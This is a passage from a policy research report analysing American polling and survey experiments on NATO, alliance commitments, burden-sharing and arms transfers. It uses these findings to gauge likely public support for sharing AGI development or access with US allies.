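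Support for Ukraine, which has no alliance treaty with the United States, was less durable. Smeltz (2026), in *Fewer Americans Support Providing Economic and Military Aid to Ukraine*, reports that the share who favoured sending arms fell from 58 percent in July to 49 percent in late November. The contrast could mean that a treaty steadies opinion, or that people support a hypothetical war more readily than real shipments from shrinking American stockpiles.

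Survey experiments can separate the effect of an alliance on support for intervention from the effects of a country's other traits. Researchers describe a hypothetical attack on a country, tell some respondents that the country is an ally and others that it is not, and ask whether the United States should intervene. Because respondents are assigned to the two versions at random, any difference between the groups beyond sampling error comes from the alliance.

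Tomz and Weeks (2021), in *Military Alliances and Public Support for War*, ran the first experiments of this kind on the American public. They found that an alliance greatly increased willingness to intervene, because respondents feared that the United States would lose its reputation for keeping promises if it stood aside, and because they felt a moral obligation to help, out of fairness and loyalty. The alliance made the most difference when intervention was costly, when the United States had little at stake and when the country under attack was not a democracy. This may be partly because many people would defend a friendly democracy even without a treaty, so a treaty has less room to increase support.

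Later work has extended the method. *How membership in the North Atlantic Treaty Organization transforms public support* reports how 14,000 voters in 13 NATO countries responded to a hypothetical attack. *Alliance Commitment in an Era of Partisan Polarization* (2023) reports four experiments with American voters on South Korea. When the description contained no party signals, voters supported South Korea even at the risk of military casualties or economic costs, though Republicans did so less than Democrats. Stronger appeals to party identity had sizeable effects on their answers, so party politics can evidently affect support even for a treaty commitment.

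A formal AGI agreement might create a similar sense of obligation, since both of the motives that Tomz and Weeks identified could apply. One is concern for reputation, because a government that broke its word on AGI might lead allies to doubt its word on defence. The other is fairness, which would matter most where allies had already done their part. Under Forethought's plan, for example, some countries would stop training frontier models in return for equity. If Washington withheld the equity after they had stopped, many Americans might see that as cheating. Allies that had bought access could make a weaker appeal to fairness, since they would have received what they paid for until their access ended.

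The comparison has limits. Tomz and Weeks measured whether people would honour an existing commitment, and someone who thinks countries should keep their promises may still oppose making a new one. An invasion also has visible victims, and voters probably wouldn't feel the same loyalty towards a foreign ministry that has lost its vote on releasing a model. Finally, respondents learn about the alliance from the researchers, whereas many voters might never hear that an AGI agreement existed.

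The same kind of experiment could test the idea directly. Peace Research Center Prague's *How do military alliances shape support for military interventions globally?* describes a design that varies four facts about an attack, including whether the victim has an alliance with the respondent's country. Each fact has two versions, which makes 16 scenarios. A researcher interested in AGI could instead vary whether a formal agreement exists, whether the ally has contributed money, whether honouring the agreement would eliminate American jobs and whether the ally has recently refused to help in a war. Respondents would then decide whether Washington should keep its side of the deal.

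An agreement's wording would also affect how strongly it bound anyone. Defence treaties often leave governments some choice about how to respond to an attack, and leaders can argue that a particular case falls outside the promise. If an agreement had guaranteed allied access when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026, critics could have called the order a broken promise. If the agreement had also included a national security exception, officials could have replied that they were keeping to its terms.

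## The partisan gap and the divisions among Republicans

Republicans were once slightly more supportive of NATO than Democrats. By June 2025, Democrats were 32 percentage points more likely to support the American commitment to the alliance, the widest gap since the Chicago Council began asking in 1974. Republican opinion has also become hard to gauge, with four polls between February and June 2026 putting the share who see value in the alliance at 38 to 64 percent.

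### How the gap opened

The Chicago Council on Global Affairs asks whether the United States should increase its commitment to NATO, keep it as it is, decrease it or withdraw entirely. The table shows the share in each party who would keep or increase it. The figures up to 2025 come from a series the Council published before that year's NATO summit (Chicago Council on Global Affairs 2025), and the last row comes from its June 2026 survey.

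| Year | Republicans (%) | Democrats (%) | Democratic lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 60 | 57 | −3 |
| 1986 | 83 | 65 | −18 |
| 2002 | 75 | 82 | 7 |
| 2014 | 73 | 84 | 11 |
| 2020 | 60 | 85 | 25 |
| 2022 | 75 | 90 | 15 |
| 2024 | 68 | 88 | 20 |
| 2025 | 59 | 91 | 32 |
| 2026 | 55 | 86 | 31 |

Between 1974 and 2025, Republican support fell by one point while Democratic support rose by 34, so the gap over that period comes almost entirely from Democrats. Since 2002, however, Republican support has fallen 16 points and Democratic support has risen nine. In 2026, 44 percent of Democrats wanted to increase the commitment, compared with 7 percent of Republicans.

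The record gap may be partly due to chance. The June 2025 poll had 1,026 respondents, probably about 300 from each party, so the margin of error for the gap is around 6.5 points. The previous record of 25 points was only seven points lower and had its own margin of error. The change since 2002 is much too large to be explained by chance.

Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues review 50 years of the Council's surveys in *The Growing Partisan Divide on US Foreign Policy*. They find that majorities in both parties still support alliances and an active US role in the world. But the parties have diverged, especially since 2015, over how to apply those principles, including whether the US should act with other countries or alone.

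The share of Americans who think the country benefits from NATO fell from 71 percent in 2021 to 59 percent in 2026, according to the Pew Research Center's *Spring 2026 Global Attitudes Survey* (2026). Democratic opinion hardly changed in those years, so most of the decline must have come from others, mainly Republicans. Pew has also asked since 2009 whether people like NATO, but it switched from telephone to online interviews around 2020, so the older and newer figures are not strictly comparable. In its spring 2020 telephone poll, 20 percent gave no opinion, compared with 4 percent in an online poll that March.

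On some questions the gap is small or shrinking. The Council asks who benefits from American alliances, without naming NATO. Between June 2025 and June 2026, the share who saw a benefit for the United States rose from 63 to 66 percent among Republicans and fell from 83 to 76 percent among Democrats, halving the gap from 20 points to 10. With about 300 people from each party in each poll, a change of that size is near the limit of what chance could produce. But the results suggest that Republicans' doubts about NATO haven't spread to alliances generally.

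Confidence that European allies would help defend the United States fell especially steeply among Democrats, by 24 points. Most Democrats seem to blame the Trump administration, since 69 percent expect relations with Europe to improve under a new one. Only 29 percent of Republicans expect that. The most common Republican answer, at 42 percent, was that relations are the same as under previous administrations. Many of the Americans who no longer count on Europe might therefore welcome an offer that repaired the relationship.

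### Four polls of Republicans

The four polls that seem to disagree about Republicans come from Annenberg, Pew, the Reagan Institute and the Chicago Council. The exact questions are in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *NATO and Foreign Intervention* (2026), Pew's questionnaire and the Reagan Institute's *U.S. National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2026). The Reagan figure for Republicans appears in Phillips's Fox News report, *Most Trump supporters still back NATO despite years of Trump's criticism* (2026). In the table, text in quotation marks is the pollster's wording and the rest is paraphrase.

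| Poll and 2026 dates | Question | Answers offered | Panel | Republicans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 17 February–20 March | How important, if at all, it is "that the U.S. remains a member" of NATO | Five steps down to "not at all", plus "not sure"; the top three count | Probability | 44 |
| Pew Research Center, 23–29 March | How much, if at all, "the U.S. benefits from being a member" of NATO | A great deal, a fair amount, not too much, not at all; the first two count | Probability | 38 |
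| Reagan Institute, 26 May–3 June | How much "keeping the U.S. in the NATO alliance" matters to security and prosperity | A great deal, somewhat, not much, not at all; the first two count | Mixed: telephone, online panel and text message | 64 |
| Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 5–8 June | Whether the alliance with Europe puts the United States in a stronger or weaker position in the world | Stronger, weaker, no difference | Probability | 55 |

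The questions in the table differ too much to show that Republicans turned against NATO early in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February, and came back by June. People can think membership is important without thinking that their own country gets much out of it. In Annenberg's survey, which asked the same people both questions, 44 percent of Republicans called membership at least moderately important, but only 34 percent said that it benefits American security at least a moderate amount. The second figure is close to Pew's 38 percent on a very similar question, so the two polls broadly agree.

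Differences in the answer options explain much of the gap between Annenberg's 44 percent and the Reagan Institute's 64. Annenberg offered "not sure", which 20 percent of Republicans chose. Excluding them raises the share who call membership important to 55 percent. Another 22 percent of Republicans said membership was only a little important. The Reagan Institute didn't offer that answer. Its closest options were "somewhat", which counts as support, and "not much", which doesn't. If half of that 22 percent had chosen "somewhat", Annenberg's figure among Republicans with an opinion would have been about 69 percent. That split is a guess, but it shows that the two polls could reflect the same opinions.

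The Council's 55 percent is the hardest to compare with the others. The Council asked how the alliance with Europe affects America's position in the world, and 36 percent of Republicans answered that it makes no difference. Democrats were only six points more likely than Republicans to say "stronger", a gap well within the margin of error, whereas the gap on Pew's question was 44 points. Perhaps the name "NATO" now prompts a more partisan response than "alliance with Europe" does. Or Democrats may have rated the alliance lower than usual because they think Trump has damaged it.

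The best evidence of real change comes from pollsters who repeated their own questions. Pew used the same wording in both years, and the fall it found among Republicans, from 49 to 38 percent, is too large to be noise in a survey of 3,507 people. The Reagan Institute's *Americans’ Confidence in Military Lowest Since 2018 As Support Grows For NATO* (2025) reports that the share of Republicans who view NATO favourably rose from 50 percent in June 2025 to 60 percent that November, after allies had promised Trump higher defence spending. By June 2026, the institute found, the share had fallen back to 52 percent. Its questionnaire shows that this question went to half the sample, or roughly 260 Republicans, so chance could account for much of the latest fall.

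Republicans' views of the U.S. commitment to NATO changed less. Gallup's *Top U.S. Foreign Policy Priority* (2026) reports that before the war, 58 percent of Republicans wanted to keep or increase it. The Council's figures on almost the same question were 59 percent in June 2025 and 55 percent a year later, and the differences among these three figures could be noise. The share of Republicans who like NATO also held roughly steady in Pew's polls, at 42 percent in 2026. Republicans seem to have concluded that NATO does less for the United States, but most still do not want to reduce the U.S. commitment.

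The war is the most obvious explanation for Pew's result, but the quarrel over Greenland also flared up in the year between Pew's two surveys. Annenberg's data could help settle the matter, because it interviewed 659 people between 17 February and 1 March, almost entirely before the war, and another 671 between 9 and 20 March. Its published party figures combine the two groups. Separating them would show whether Republicans interviewed after the war began were more negative, although each group would include only a couple of hundred Republicans.

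### Would Republicans leave NATO?

Polls differ even more on withdrawal. *Results from the Reagan Institute Summer Survey* (Shaw, Anderson and Classen, 2026) reports that 56 percent of Republicans said in June 2026 that they would support leaving NATO. In YouGov's *NATO poll results* (2026), from late April, 28 percent of Republicans wanted to withdraw and 38 percent wanted to remain. Gallup's figure for withdrawal in February was 13 percent.

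Some Republicans may have changed their minds after an interview published on 1 April, in which Trump said he was strongly considering withdrawal. But the differences in the answers pollsters offered probably explain most of the range. The Reagan Institute asked people to support or oppose withdrawal, so anyone dissatisfied with NATO could express it only by supporting withdrawal. YouGov added "not sure", which 34 percent of Republicans chose. Gallup let people ask for a smaller commitment within the alliance, and 28 percent of Republicans did.

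Many Republicans gave the Reagan Institute answers that seem to conflict. Since 64 percent said keeping the United States in NATO matters and 56 percent would support leaving, at least a fifth must have said both. And since 71 percent would use military force to defend a NATO ally under attack, at least a quarter would both defend an ally and support leaving NATO. Some may see the threat of withdrawal as a way to get more from Europe. Others may have agreed with whatever they had just heard.

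A yes-or-no question about sharing AGI with allies would probably exaggerate how settled Republicans' views are. If a poll also offered a more limited arrangement, such as selling AGI to allies without giving them a vote, many Republicans who oppose a partnership might accept it.

### Trump supporters, MAGA Republicans and the young

Republicans differ among themselves about NATO almost as much as the two parties differ from each other. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 28 percent of Republicans who put Trump ahead of the party called NATO membership at least moderately important, 31 points lower than the share among those who put the party first. The share was 38 percent among those who supported both equally and 41 percent among those who supported neither.

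Annenberg warns that these groups are small but does not publish their sizes. If the survey reached about 400 Republicans and they divided evenly, each group would have about 100 people. After weighting, the margin of error would be about 13 points for each group and about 18 points for the difference between two groups. The 31-point difference would exceed that margin, but the 10-point difference between Trump's supporters and those who support both equally would not.

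The Reagan Institute divides Republicans by whether they support the MAGA movement, which 72 percent of them do. MAGA supporters are a much broader group than those who put Trump ahead of the party. Of the 373 MAGA Republicans in the institute's June sample, 63 percent would support withdrawing from NATO. The figure for all Republicans is 56 percent, so it must be roughly 38 percent among the remaining 150 or so.

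The two organisations got very different results on how Trump's base feels about NATO. The Reagan Institute found that 48 percent of MAGA Republicans viewed it favourably, while Annenberg found that only 6 percent of those who put Trump first did. One reason is that Annenberg's group is narrower. Another is that Annenberg let people say that their opinion was neither favourable nor unfavourable, or that they didn't know, and 49 percent of this group gave one of those answers. But 44 percent were unfavourable, so the extra answers don't fully explain the low figure.

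Younger Republicans are friendlier to NATO than older ones. In Pew's March survey, 49 percent of Republicans under 50 had a favourable view of the alliance, compared with 34 percent of those aged 50 and over. Democrats showed the reverse pattern, at 71 percent of the younger group and 80 percent of the older. The partisan gap was 46 points among people aged 50 and over and 22 points among people under 50. Younger Republicans were also less confident that Trump makes good decisions about working with NATO, with 52 percent expressing confidence compared with 74 percent of older Republicans.

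The same difference appears inside the MAGA movement. The Reagan Institute interviewed extra MAGA Republicans under 30, bringing that group to 338. Of these, 70 percent said that staying in NATO matters, compared with 61 percent of MAGA Republicans of all ages, and 62 percent viewed NATO favourably, compared with 48 percent. Both differences are probably real given the sample sizes, although only half of each group appears to have been asked about favourability. But 56 percent of the young group would support withdrawal, and 72 percent agreed that the country would do better to withdraw from international affairs and concentrate on problems at home. Their more favourable view of NATO is therefore weak evidence that they would support a new commitment.

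### Acting without allies

An offer that gave allies a say in the rules would limit the United States' ability to act alone, and the parties disagree about acting alone more than about most aspects of NATO. Gallup's *Americans' Views on the Nation's Global Image and Power* (2026), from a survey on 2–16 February, reports that 48 percent of Republicans thought the United States should be willing to act without allies' support in an international crisis, compared with 8 percent of Democrats and 27 percent of independents. Republicans were split, with 43 percent saying the country should act only with its allies.

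The split emerged after 1998, when Gallup found that 77 percent of Republicans and 71 percent of Democrats opposed acting alone. Gallup did not ask the question again until 2026, so its figures can't show when the parties diverged. The 2026 survey ended before the war with Iran, so the war cannot have caused the difference.

The Council has asked a question closer to the AGI case, about whether the United States should be more willing to make decisions with allies even if it must sometimes accept "a policy that is not its first choice". In June 2025, 79 percent of Democrats agreed, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. This 41-point gap is wider than the record gap on commitment to NATO. Sixty percent of Republicans disagreed, so few were undecided.

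If the United States lost a vote inside an AGI project, it would have to settle for a second-choice policy, so 38 percent is a rough guide to how many Republicans might accept giving allies some power over the project's decisions. Support for an allied veto would probably be lower, because the question was only about giving way "sometimes", and a veto could block a decision that Americans considered vital.

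In other respects, Republicans favor engagement with the world. In the Reagan Institute's June survey, 71 percent of them wanted the United States to be more engaged and take the lead, up from 48 percent two years earlier. Among Democrats the figure was 55 percent. Gallup found that 73 percent of Republicans and 31 percent of Democrats consider it important for the country to be first in the world economically. Wanting to lead without sharing decisions fits Trubowitz and Burgoon's description of nationalists. Republicans who care about economic primacy would presumably also dislike giving away a share of the gains from AGI.

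### An offer from a president of either party

A Republican president who offered allies a say in the rules would need support from outside the party. If opinion on AGI resembled opinion on compromise with allies, most Republicans would be opposed and most supporters would be Democrats and independents. But Democrats might not give the president credit. Only 11 percent of Democrats told Pew they were confident in Trump's decisions on working with NATO. The Reagan Institute (2026) found that the share of Democrats who consider American involvement abroad good for the world fell from 65 to 49 percent in a year, which suggests that some judge foreign policy by who conducts it.

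A Republican president would find it easier to win support for an offer that brought the United States a visible benefit. The Reagan Institute gave half its sample reasons to stay in NATO and asked whether each made them more supportive. Sixty-nine percent of Republicans said they were more supportive because of the argument that allies strengthen the American defence industry and give the country more access to military technology, as did 68 percent of all respondents who wanted to withdraw. These figures overstate the argument's persuasive effect, because respondents heard no opposing arguments and those who already supported NATO could also answer "more". Still, joint development could have the same appeal if allies supplied chips, researchers or money. Competition with China might also help, because the Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2026) found in July 2025 that 66 percent of Republicans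 and 44 percent of Democrats saw China as a critical threat.

A Democratic president would start with more support in their own party, though perhaps less than polls under Trump suggest. In 2024, under Joe Biden, 71 percent of Democrats accepted compromise with allies, compared with 79 to 84 percent in the Council's four surveys under Trump. Democrats may value allies partly as a restraint on a president they distrust. Among Republicans, 46 percent accepted compromise in 2024, more than in any of the surveys under Trump, so the gap between the parties was only 25 points. These 2024 figures come from a single survey in Biden's term, but Republican support for the commitment to NATO was also higher in 2022, 2023 and 2024 than in 2025 or 2026, probably partly because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

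Republicans therefore don't automatically turn against allies when a Democrat is in office. But NATO was an old commitment, and a new one on AGI would give a Republican opposition more to attack. How much those attacks moved voters would depend on how far voters take their opinions from party leaders. A Democratic president's agreement would also have to survive the next Republican administration, and Republican voters might mostly dislike any clause that let allies overrule Washington. The same clause might last longer if a Republican had signed it, because a Democratic successor would face little pressure from their own voters to remove it.

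## What Americans expect allies to give in return

Burden-sharing is how the United States and its allies divide the costs of common defence. Americans who want allies to do more may mean that allies should spend more on their armed forces, that they should help when the United States asks, or that the United States should protect only those that pay. A person can want Germany to spend more and still want the United States to defend it if it doesn't.

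### Higher spending

In June 2025 NATO members pledged to spend 5 percent of GDP on defence and security by 2035. European allies and Canada have since increased their defence spending by 20 percent, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs. Pew Research Center's *Americans more likely to answer some NATO questions correctly than others* (2026) reports that in March only 34 percent of Americans knew that European allies' defence spending had risen in recent years, while 44 percent were not sure. In the same survey, 63 percent knew that Greenland belongs to Denmark.

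The Chicago Council suggests that higher spending may explain why more Republicans now think U.S. alliances benefit the country. But eight points of the 11-point rise since 2024 came before the 5 percent pledge, so the pledge can't explain most of it.

Hoff argues that Americans who doubt the value of alliances judge NATO by its performance, above all by whether Europeans invest in their own defence. This is Hoff's interpretation of the Reagan Institute's June 2026 survey, not a survey result. The closest evidence in the survey is how people responded to five arguments for staying in NATO. The table gives the Reagan Institute's figures for the percentage of each group who found each argument persuasive.

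| Argument | All | Democrats | Republicans | Supporters of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allies strengthen the US defence industry and its access to technology | 66 | 67 | 69 | 68 |
| Allies control most of the Arctic, which is becoming more important | 65 | 65 | 70 | 68 |
| NATO's presence in Europe deters Russia | 65 | 71 | 65 | 64 |
| Allies supported the United States in Afghanistan after 9/11 | 64 | 64 | 68 | 66 |
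| Allies have raised their defence spending at US insistence | 60 | 63 | 63 | 60 |

The spending argument came last in every group. The differences are only a few points, but they are some evidence against the view that Americans care most about spending. Perhaps the argument reminds people that allies used to spend too little, whereas most of the other arguments describe something the United States gets.

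Some Americans still complain that Europe spends too little. In *Americans' views of the U.S. alliance with Europe*, an NPR report, Langfitt (2026) interviewed a critic of Trump who nevertheless supported pressing Europe to spend more. A retired mechanic said that Europeans were doing nothing for Ukraine, although the EU and its members had mobilised more than $71 billion in military support. A few interviews can't show how widespread such views are.

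Polls from the same month show that Americans were worried about NATO but still willing to defend its members. Ipsos' *Americans oppose using military force to take possession of Greenland* (2026) reports that two in three feared that Trump's attempt to acquire the island would damage NATO and relations with European allies. YouGov (2026) found that 67 percent would defend a NATO country under attack, including 63 percent of Republicans. Seventy-six percent of Republicans thought the United States had the upper hand in its relationship with Europe, while 51 percent of Democrats thought Europe did. Republicans who hold this view may expect allies to contribute without getting much in return.

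### Help when asked

In late March 2026 YouGov asked 1,098 adult citizens whether allies should agree to help if the United States asked, and whether the United States should agree to help if allies asked. A random half answered the question about allies helping the United States first, and the other half answered it second. The last two columns of the table show how the order affected support for helping allies.

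| Group | Allies should help the US (%) | US should help allies (%) | US should help, when asked first (%) | US should help, when asked second (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 39 | 60 | 61 | 59 |
| Independents | 47 | 46 | 41 | 50 |
| Republicans | 73 | 58 | 52 | 64 |
| MAGA Republicans | not reported | not reported | 53 | 74 |

Republicans expected more help from allies than they were willing to give, while the reverse was true of Democrats. This difference does not show in the national figures, which are almost equal. Still, only 22 percent of Democrats said that allies should not help, and 39 percent were not sure.

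The war with Iran, then a month old, probably explains much of the difference. In the same survey, 67 percent of Republicans and 7 percent of Democrats called the military action justified. Democrats who opposed the war had a reason not to want allies to join it, and "if the U.S. asked" meant, in practice, if Trump asked. YouGov could test this by repeating the question in peacetime or under a Democratic president.

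YouGov designed the experiment to explain a surprising result in an earlier poll, in which 76 percent of Republicans and 57 percent of Democrats were willing to help allies. That poll had first asked whether allies should help the United States, and YouGov suspected that people who had just said yes felt bound to offer the same in return. The experiment supports this. Republicans were 13 points more willing to help allies when they had first considered what allies owed the United States (the rounded figures in the table differ by 12). The effect was 21 points among MAGA Republicans, and there was no sign of it among Democrats. The order of the questions made almost no difference to what people expected of allies.

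The result for Republicans is less certain than it looks because only 314 took part, about 157 in each half. The margin of error for the difference is about 11 points before weighting, and about 16 if weighting widens it as much among Republicans as in the whole sample. The effect among MAGA supporters is probably real. The margin for that group is about 18 points if they make up 72 percent of Republicans, as they did in the Reagan Institute's June survey.

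A refusal to help may also weaken support for defending allies. Napolitan News Service (2026) surveyed 1,000 registered voters on 18 and 19 March about NATO countries that would not help the United States in the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping route that the war had closed. Voters said by 44 percent to 40 that the United States should remain committed to defending such countries. Only 25 percent of Republicans agreed, compared with 64 percent of Democrats. The share of Republicans who told the Reagan Institute in June that they would defend a NATO ally with force was 46 points higher. The Reagan Institute's question did not mention a refusal. The two questions differ in other ways too, but so wide a gap suggests that many Republicans would be less willing to defend an ally that had refused to help.

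YouGov also found falling support for NATO's defence commitment. In December 2025, according to YouGov's *Foreign Policy and the Military*, 64 percent wanted to maintain the commitment and 12 percent did not. By April 2026, YouGov's figures were 55 and 17 percent. The quarrel over Greenland may have contributed to the decline, along with the war.

### Protection only for those who pay

In February 2024 Trump said he would not defend NATO members that missed their spending targets. A week later YouGov found that 60 percent of Americans wanted to keep the commitment to other members and 13 percent wanted to drop it. Among MAGA Republicans, more wanted to keep it (47 percent) than to drop it.

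That June, the Chicago Council asked more specifically how to get allies to spend more. Smeltz and Daalder (2024), in *As NATO Reaches 75th Year, Americans Say It Is Still Essential*, report that 62 percent preferred persuasion and diplomacy, while 34 percent would withhold the American defence commitment until allies spent more. Republicans split 51 to 46, a difference within the margin of error. Among Republicans with a very favourable view of Trump, 58 percent would withhold the commitment, compared with 32 percent of other Republicans.

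An older poll, conducted by Reuters/Ipsos in 2018, found more support for conditions. *Alliance Commitment in an Era of Partisan Polarization* reports that two-thirds of Republicans and about 40 percent of Democrats said treaty commitments should not bind the United States if NATO allies spent too little. That question apparently asked only for agreement, whereas the Chicago Council offered persuasion as an alternative. Many people who like the idea of making allies spend more may prefer to persuade them.

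### What experiments on allied contributions have found

No published experiment appears to have told Americans how much an ally spends and then measured their willingness to defend it. Several similar experiments suggest that the amount matters less than how people interpret it.

*Alliance Commitment in an Era of Partisan Polarization* tested whether learning the cost of the U.S. military presence in South Korea changes people's support for helping the country in a conflict. In March 2023, each of its 625 respondents read three facts about South Korea, drawn at random from a set of six. One of the six was that the United States spends more than $3 billion a year on its military presence there. Respondents then rated their support for helping South Korea in four conflicts, on a scale from −5 to 5. Reading about the cost had little or no effect on their ratings.

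Hostile language about the same ally had a much larger effect. In a survey of 1,896 people in the winter of 2021–22, some respondents read an invented tweet about South Korea's requests for help, while a control group read a neutral description. Support for sending troops was about one point lower among Republicans who read even a mild criticism, that South Korea was "relying excessively on U.S. support", and another half a point lower among those who read that it was "ripping us off". Democrats' answers did not change significantly. Tweets that appealed to American values or to duty towards partners had no significant effect on either party, so a president defending an AGI agreement might struggle to counter its opponents' slogans.

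Other research suggests that cost can affect how much people like an alliance, even if it doesn't affect their willingness to defend an ally. *The Politics of Alliance Cohesion* (Kiratli, 2025) cites an experiment by Lee and Goidel in which emphasising NATO's cost to the United States made Americans view the alliance less favourably. It also cites earlier work by Kiratli and Ertan, which found that Americans judge their country's payments to the United Nations partly by what other countries pay.

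Kiratli's own experiment compares ways an ally can disappoint. In December 2024, 1,502 Americans each read about five invented allies. Each ally had missed the 2 percent spending target, refused to send troops to a joint operation, bought Russian and Chinese weapons, broken American sanctions or blocked a new member that Washington wanted to admit. Kiratli also varied the ally's type of government, its military strength, whether it had a formal treaty and how Washington responded.

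Respondents were most forgiving of allies that missed the spending target. On an 11-point scale, they rated an alliance with a country that had refused to send troops 0.36 points lower than one with a country that had underspent. Buying rival weapons most increased support for cutting American contributions. The differences are modest, and because every ally in the experiment had done something wrong, the results rank offences but can't show how much goodwill an ally would gain by meeting its target.

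People did want Washington to respond. Approval averaged 4.77 out of 10 when the government did nothing, and was 1.62 points higher when it reduced military support. Ending the alliance was the least popular of the four penalties, though still more popular than inaction. Respondents were more lenient towards democracies. In the original article, support for economic sanctions was about a third of a point lower when the ally was a democracy. Kiratli's summary for a general audience, *What Americans really think when European allies don't cooperate*, describes it as nearly a third lower, which would be a much larger effect.

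### An ally offers chips, electricity or money

Suppose an ally offers an American-led AGI project a guaranteed supply of chips, electricity for the project's data centres, or cash, and wants a vote on the project's rules in return.

Chips would probably be the easiest contribution to defend, because they fit the Reagan Institute's argument about industry and technology, which did well even among supporters of withdrawal. No argument in these polls closely matches electricity. The nearest is the one about the Arctic, where an ally also controls something the United States needs. Money looks weakest, because the argument about allied spending persuaded the fewest people. But that result may understate the appeal of payments into an American project. Those would reduce what Americans have to pay, whereas Americans benefit only indirectly when Germany buys tanks for its own army.

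Voters would also have to hear about the contribution. So few know about allies' higher defence spending that an administration couldn't assume they would learn about a chip supply agreement on their own. YouGov's experiment suggests describing what the ally is giving before what it would get, especially to MAGA Republicans. But the participants had only said what allies ought to do before they offered help, and offering help is different from offering a vote.

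It is untested whether an ally's contribution makes Americans more willing to share decisions with it. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs suggests that Republicans hesitate about alliances because they fear losing freedom to manoeuvre. In 2025, 38 percent of Republicans accepted compromise with allies, so a contribution would have to raise that share by more than 12 points to win a majority. If they mainly object to foreign influence over American decisions, a larger payment might even make them less willing to compromise, because it would look as if the ally had bought a say.

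The United States makes a similar exchange when it funds international organisations. Brutger and Clark find in *At What Cost?* that Americans weigh the cost of this funding against the influence it gives their country. Liberals disliked American dominance because it seemed unfair, so they might accept that an ally that pays should have a vote, though their experiment didn't test this.

The ally could also lose goodwill by using its vote. In Kiratli's experiment, people viewed an alliance less favourably when the ally had blocked a new member against Washington's wishes than when it had underspent. Of the experiment's five offences, blocking a member is the closest to vetoing the release of an AI model.

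A fairly simple experiment could test the missing link between what an ally contributes and whether Americans support giving it a vote. All respondents would read about the same ally receiving the same vote. One group would read that the ally contributes nothing, and the other three would each read that it supplies one thing: chips, electricity or money. An 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point difference from the first group would require about 390 people per group, or roughly 1,570 in all, before any allowance for weighting. Detecting the same difference among Republicans alone would take about 1,570 Republicans, several times as many as most of these polls reach.

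## Opinion on sharing weapons and military technology with allies

Most Americans accept arming countries they like and working with allies on military technology, but they oppose letting even close allies build nuclear weapons. Kim (2025) reports in *American Public Attitudes on U.S. Foreign Policy in Northeast Asia* that 56 percent favoured closer cooperation with allies on defence supply chains, while 30 percent supported stricter limits on sharing defence technology. Polls on sharing weapons are a useful guide to opinion on sharing AGI because either could make an ally more powerful, and the US government might later regret sharing it.

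### Arms sales and transfers

A country that receives American weapons decides how to use them. The United States can't easily take the weapons back, but it keeps some influence because the recipient usually needs American ammunition and spare parts.

In 2019 the Chicago Council on Global Affairs asked whether selling weapons to other countries makes the United States safer. Seventy percent of Americans said it makes the country less safe, 20 percent said it makes no difference and 9 percent said it makes the country safer. Seventy-five percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans said it makes the country less safe.

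That result probably overstates opposition to arming allies. "Other countries" includes Saudi Arabia, which was then using American weapons in Yemen's civil war, and the same survey included a question about the Saudis. Modern Diplomacy's *What Affects U.S. Public Support for Military Weapons Sales to Foreign Countries?* (2025) suggests that framing the question around safety may also have increased opposition. It contrasts the result with a 2024 Council survey in which a majority supported selling weapons to Ukraine.

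Americans are much more likely to support arms sales when a survey names a well-liked ally. *Messaging and the Bomb* (Kwong 2024) cites a 2021 Council survey in which 73 percent of Americans supported selling arms and military equipment to Australia. Ivo Daalder, then the Council's president, told a Washington audience in 2019 that the public was more supportive of sales to allies. Defense One (2019) reports that he named Taiwan as the one exception, since majorities in both parties thought selling it arms was a bad idea.

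The recipients pollsters have asked about most recently are Ukraine, Taiwan and Israel. None has a defence treaty with the United States, so the results are only indirect evidence of opinion on sharing with treaty allies.

Smeltz reports that in November 2026, 53 percent of Americans favoured economic aid to Ukraine, but slightly under half favoured sending more arms. Yet 61 percent wanted the United States to maintain or increase its military assistance. Smeltz suggests that some of them wrongly believe the United States is still supplying Kyiv directly, although there has been no major new authorisation of aid since Trump returned to office. If people can be mistaken about aid to a country that has been in the news for years, many will also be guessing when asked whether Washington should share "more" AI with allies.

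Support for sending Taiwan more military equipment if China invaded grew in 2025. The Reagan Institute asked half of its sample about this that autumn, and 71 percent were in favor, up from 56 percent a year earlier, while opposition fell from 32 to 18 percent. This is consistent with what Daalder said in 2019, because people can oppose sales in peacetime and still want to help a country under attack. The 71 percent figure may be out of date, since the Jerusalem Post reports that support for overseas military commitments had declined by the institute's November 2026 survey.

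In that 2026 survey, opposition to sending weapons to Israel exceeded support for the first time since the institute began asking in May 2024. Among Americans under 30, 60 percent opposed sending them and 35 percent supported it. But 58 percent of all respondents called Israel an ally. Support for sending weapons must have been below 50 percent, so at least 8 percent of the public considered Israel an ally but did not support arming it. The division probably follows party lines, since Republicans were 23 points more likely than Democrats to call Israel an ally.

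### Nuclear-powered submarines

AUKUS, the security pact that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in 2021, involves much more sensitive technology than most arms sales. Australia is to buy three to five Virginia-class submarines from the United States and then develop a new class with Britain, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. The submarines' reactors will use highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in bombs, though the vessels will not carry nuclear weapons.

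Americans who have a view on sharing weapons and military technology with allies tend to approve of it. The United States Studies Centre's *Allies and partners poll 2026* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans in May, reports that 34 percent thought it a good idea for Australia to have nuclear-powered submarines. Between 10 and 20 percent disagreed, and about half took neither side. Among those who took a side, between 63 and 77 percent were in favour.

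Few people seem to have followed AUKUS. In January 2022, four months after the three governments announced the pact, 51 percent of the Americans in Kwong's survey said they did not follow the submarine plan "at all closely". More than three years later, *Allies and partners poll 2025* (Garrett, Kalinauskas and Mondschein, 2025) found that 58 percent were undecided or didn't know whether AUKUS makes Asia safer, while only 4 percent thought it makes Asia less safe. In 2026 about half were still uncertain.

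This uncertainty extends to Australia's record as an ally. Bondi Partners (2026), an advisory firm founded by a former Australian ambassador to Washington, commissioned a YouGov poll in March. In it, 57 percent of Americans said their country benefits from the alliance with Australia, but 49 percent had no opinion or didn't know whether Australia does its fair share.

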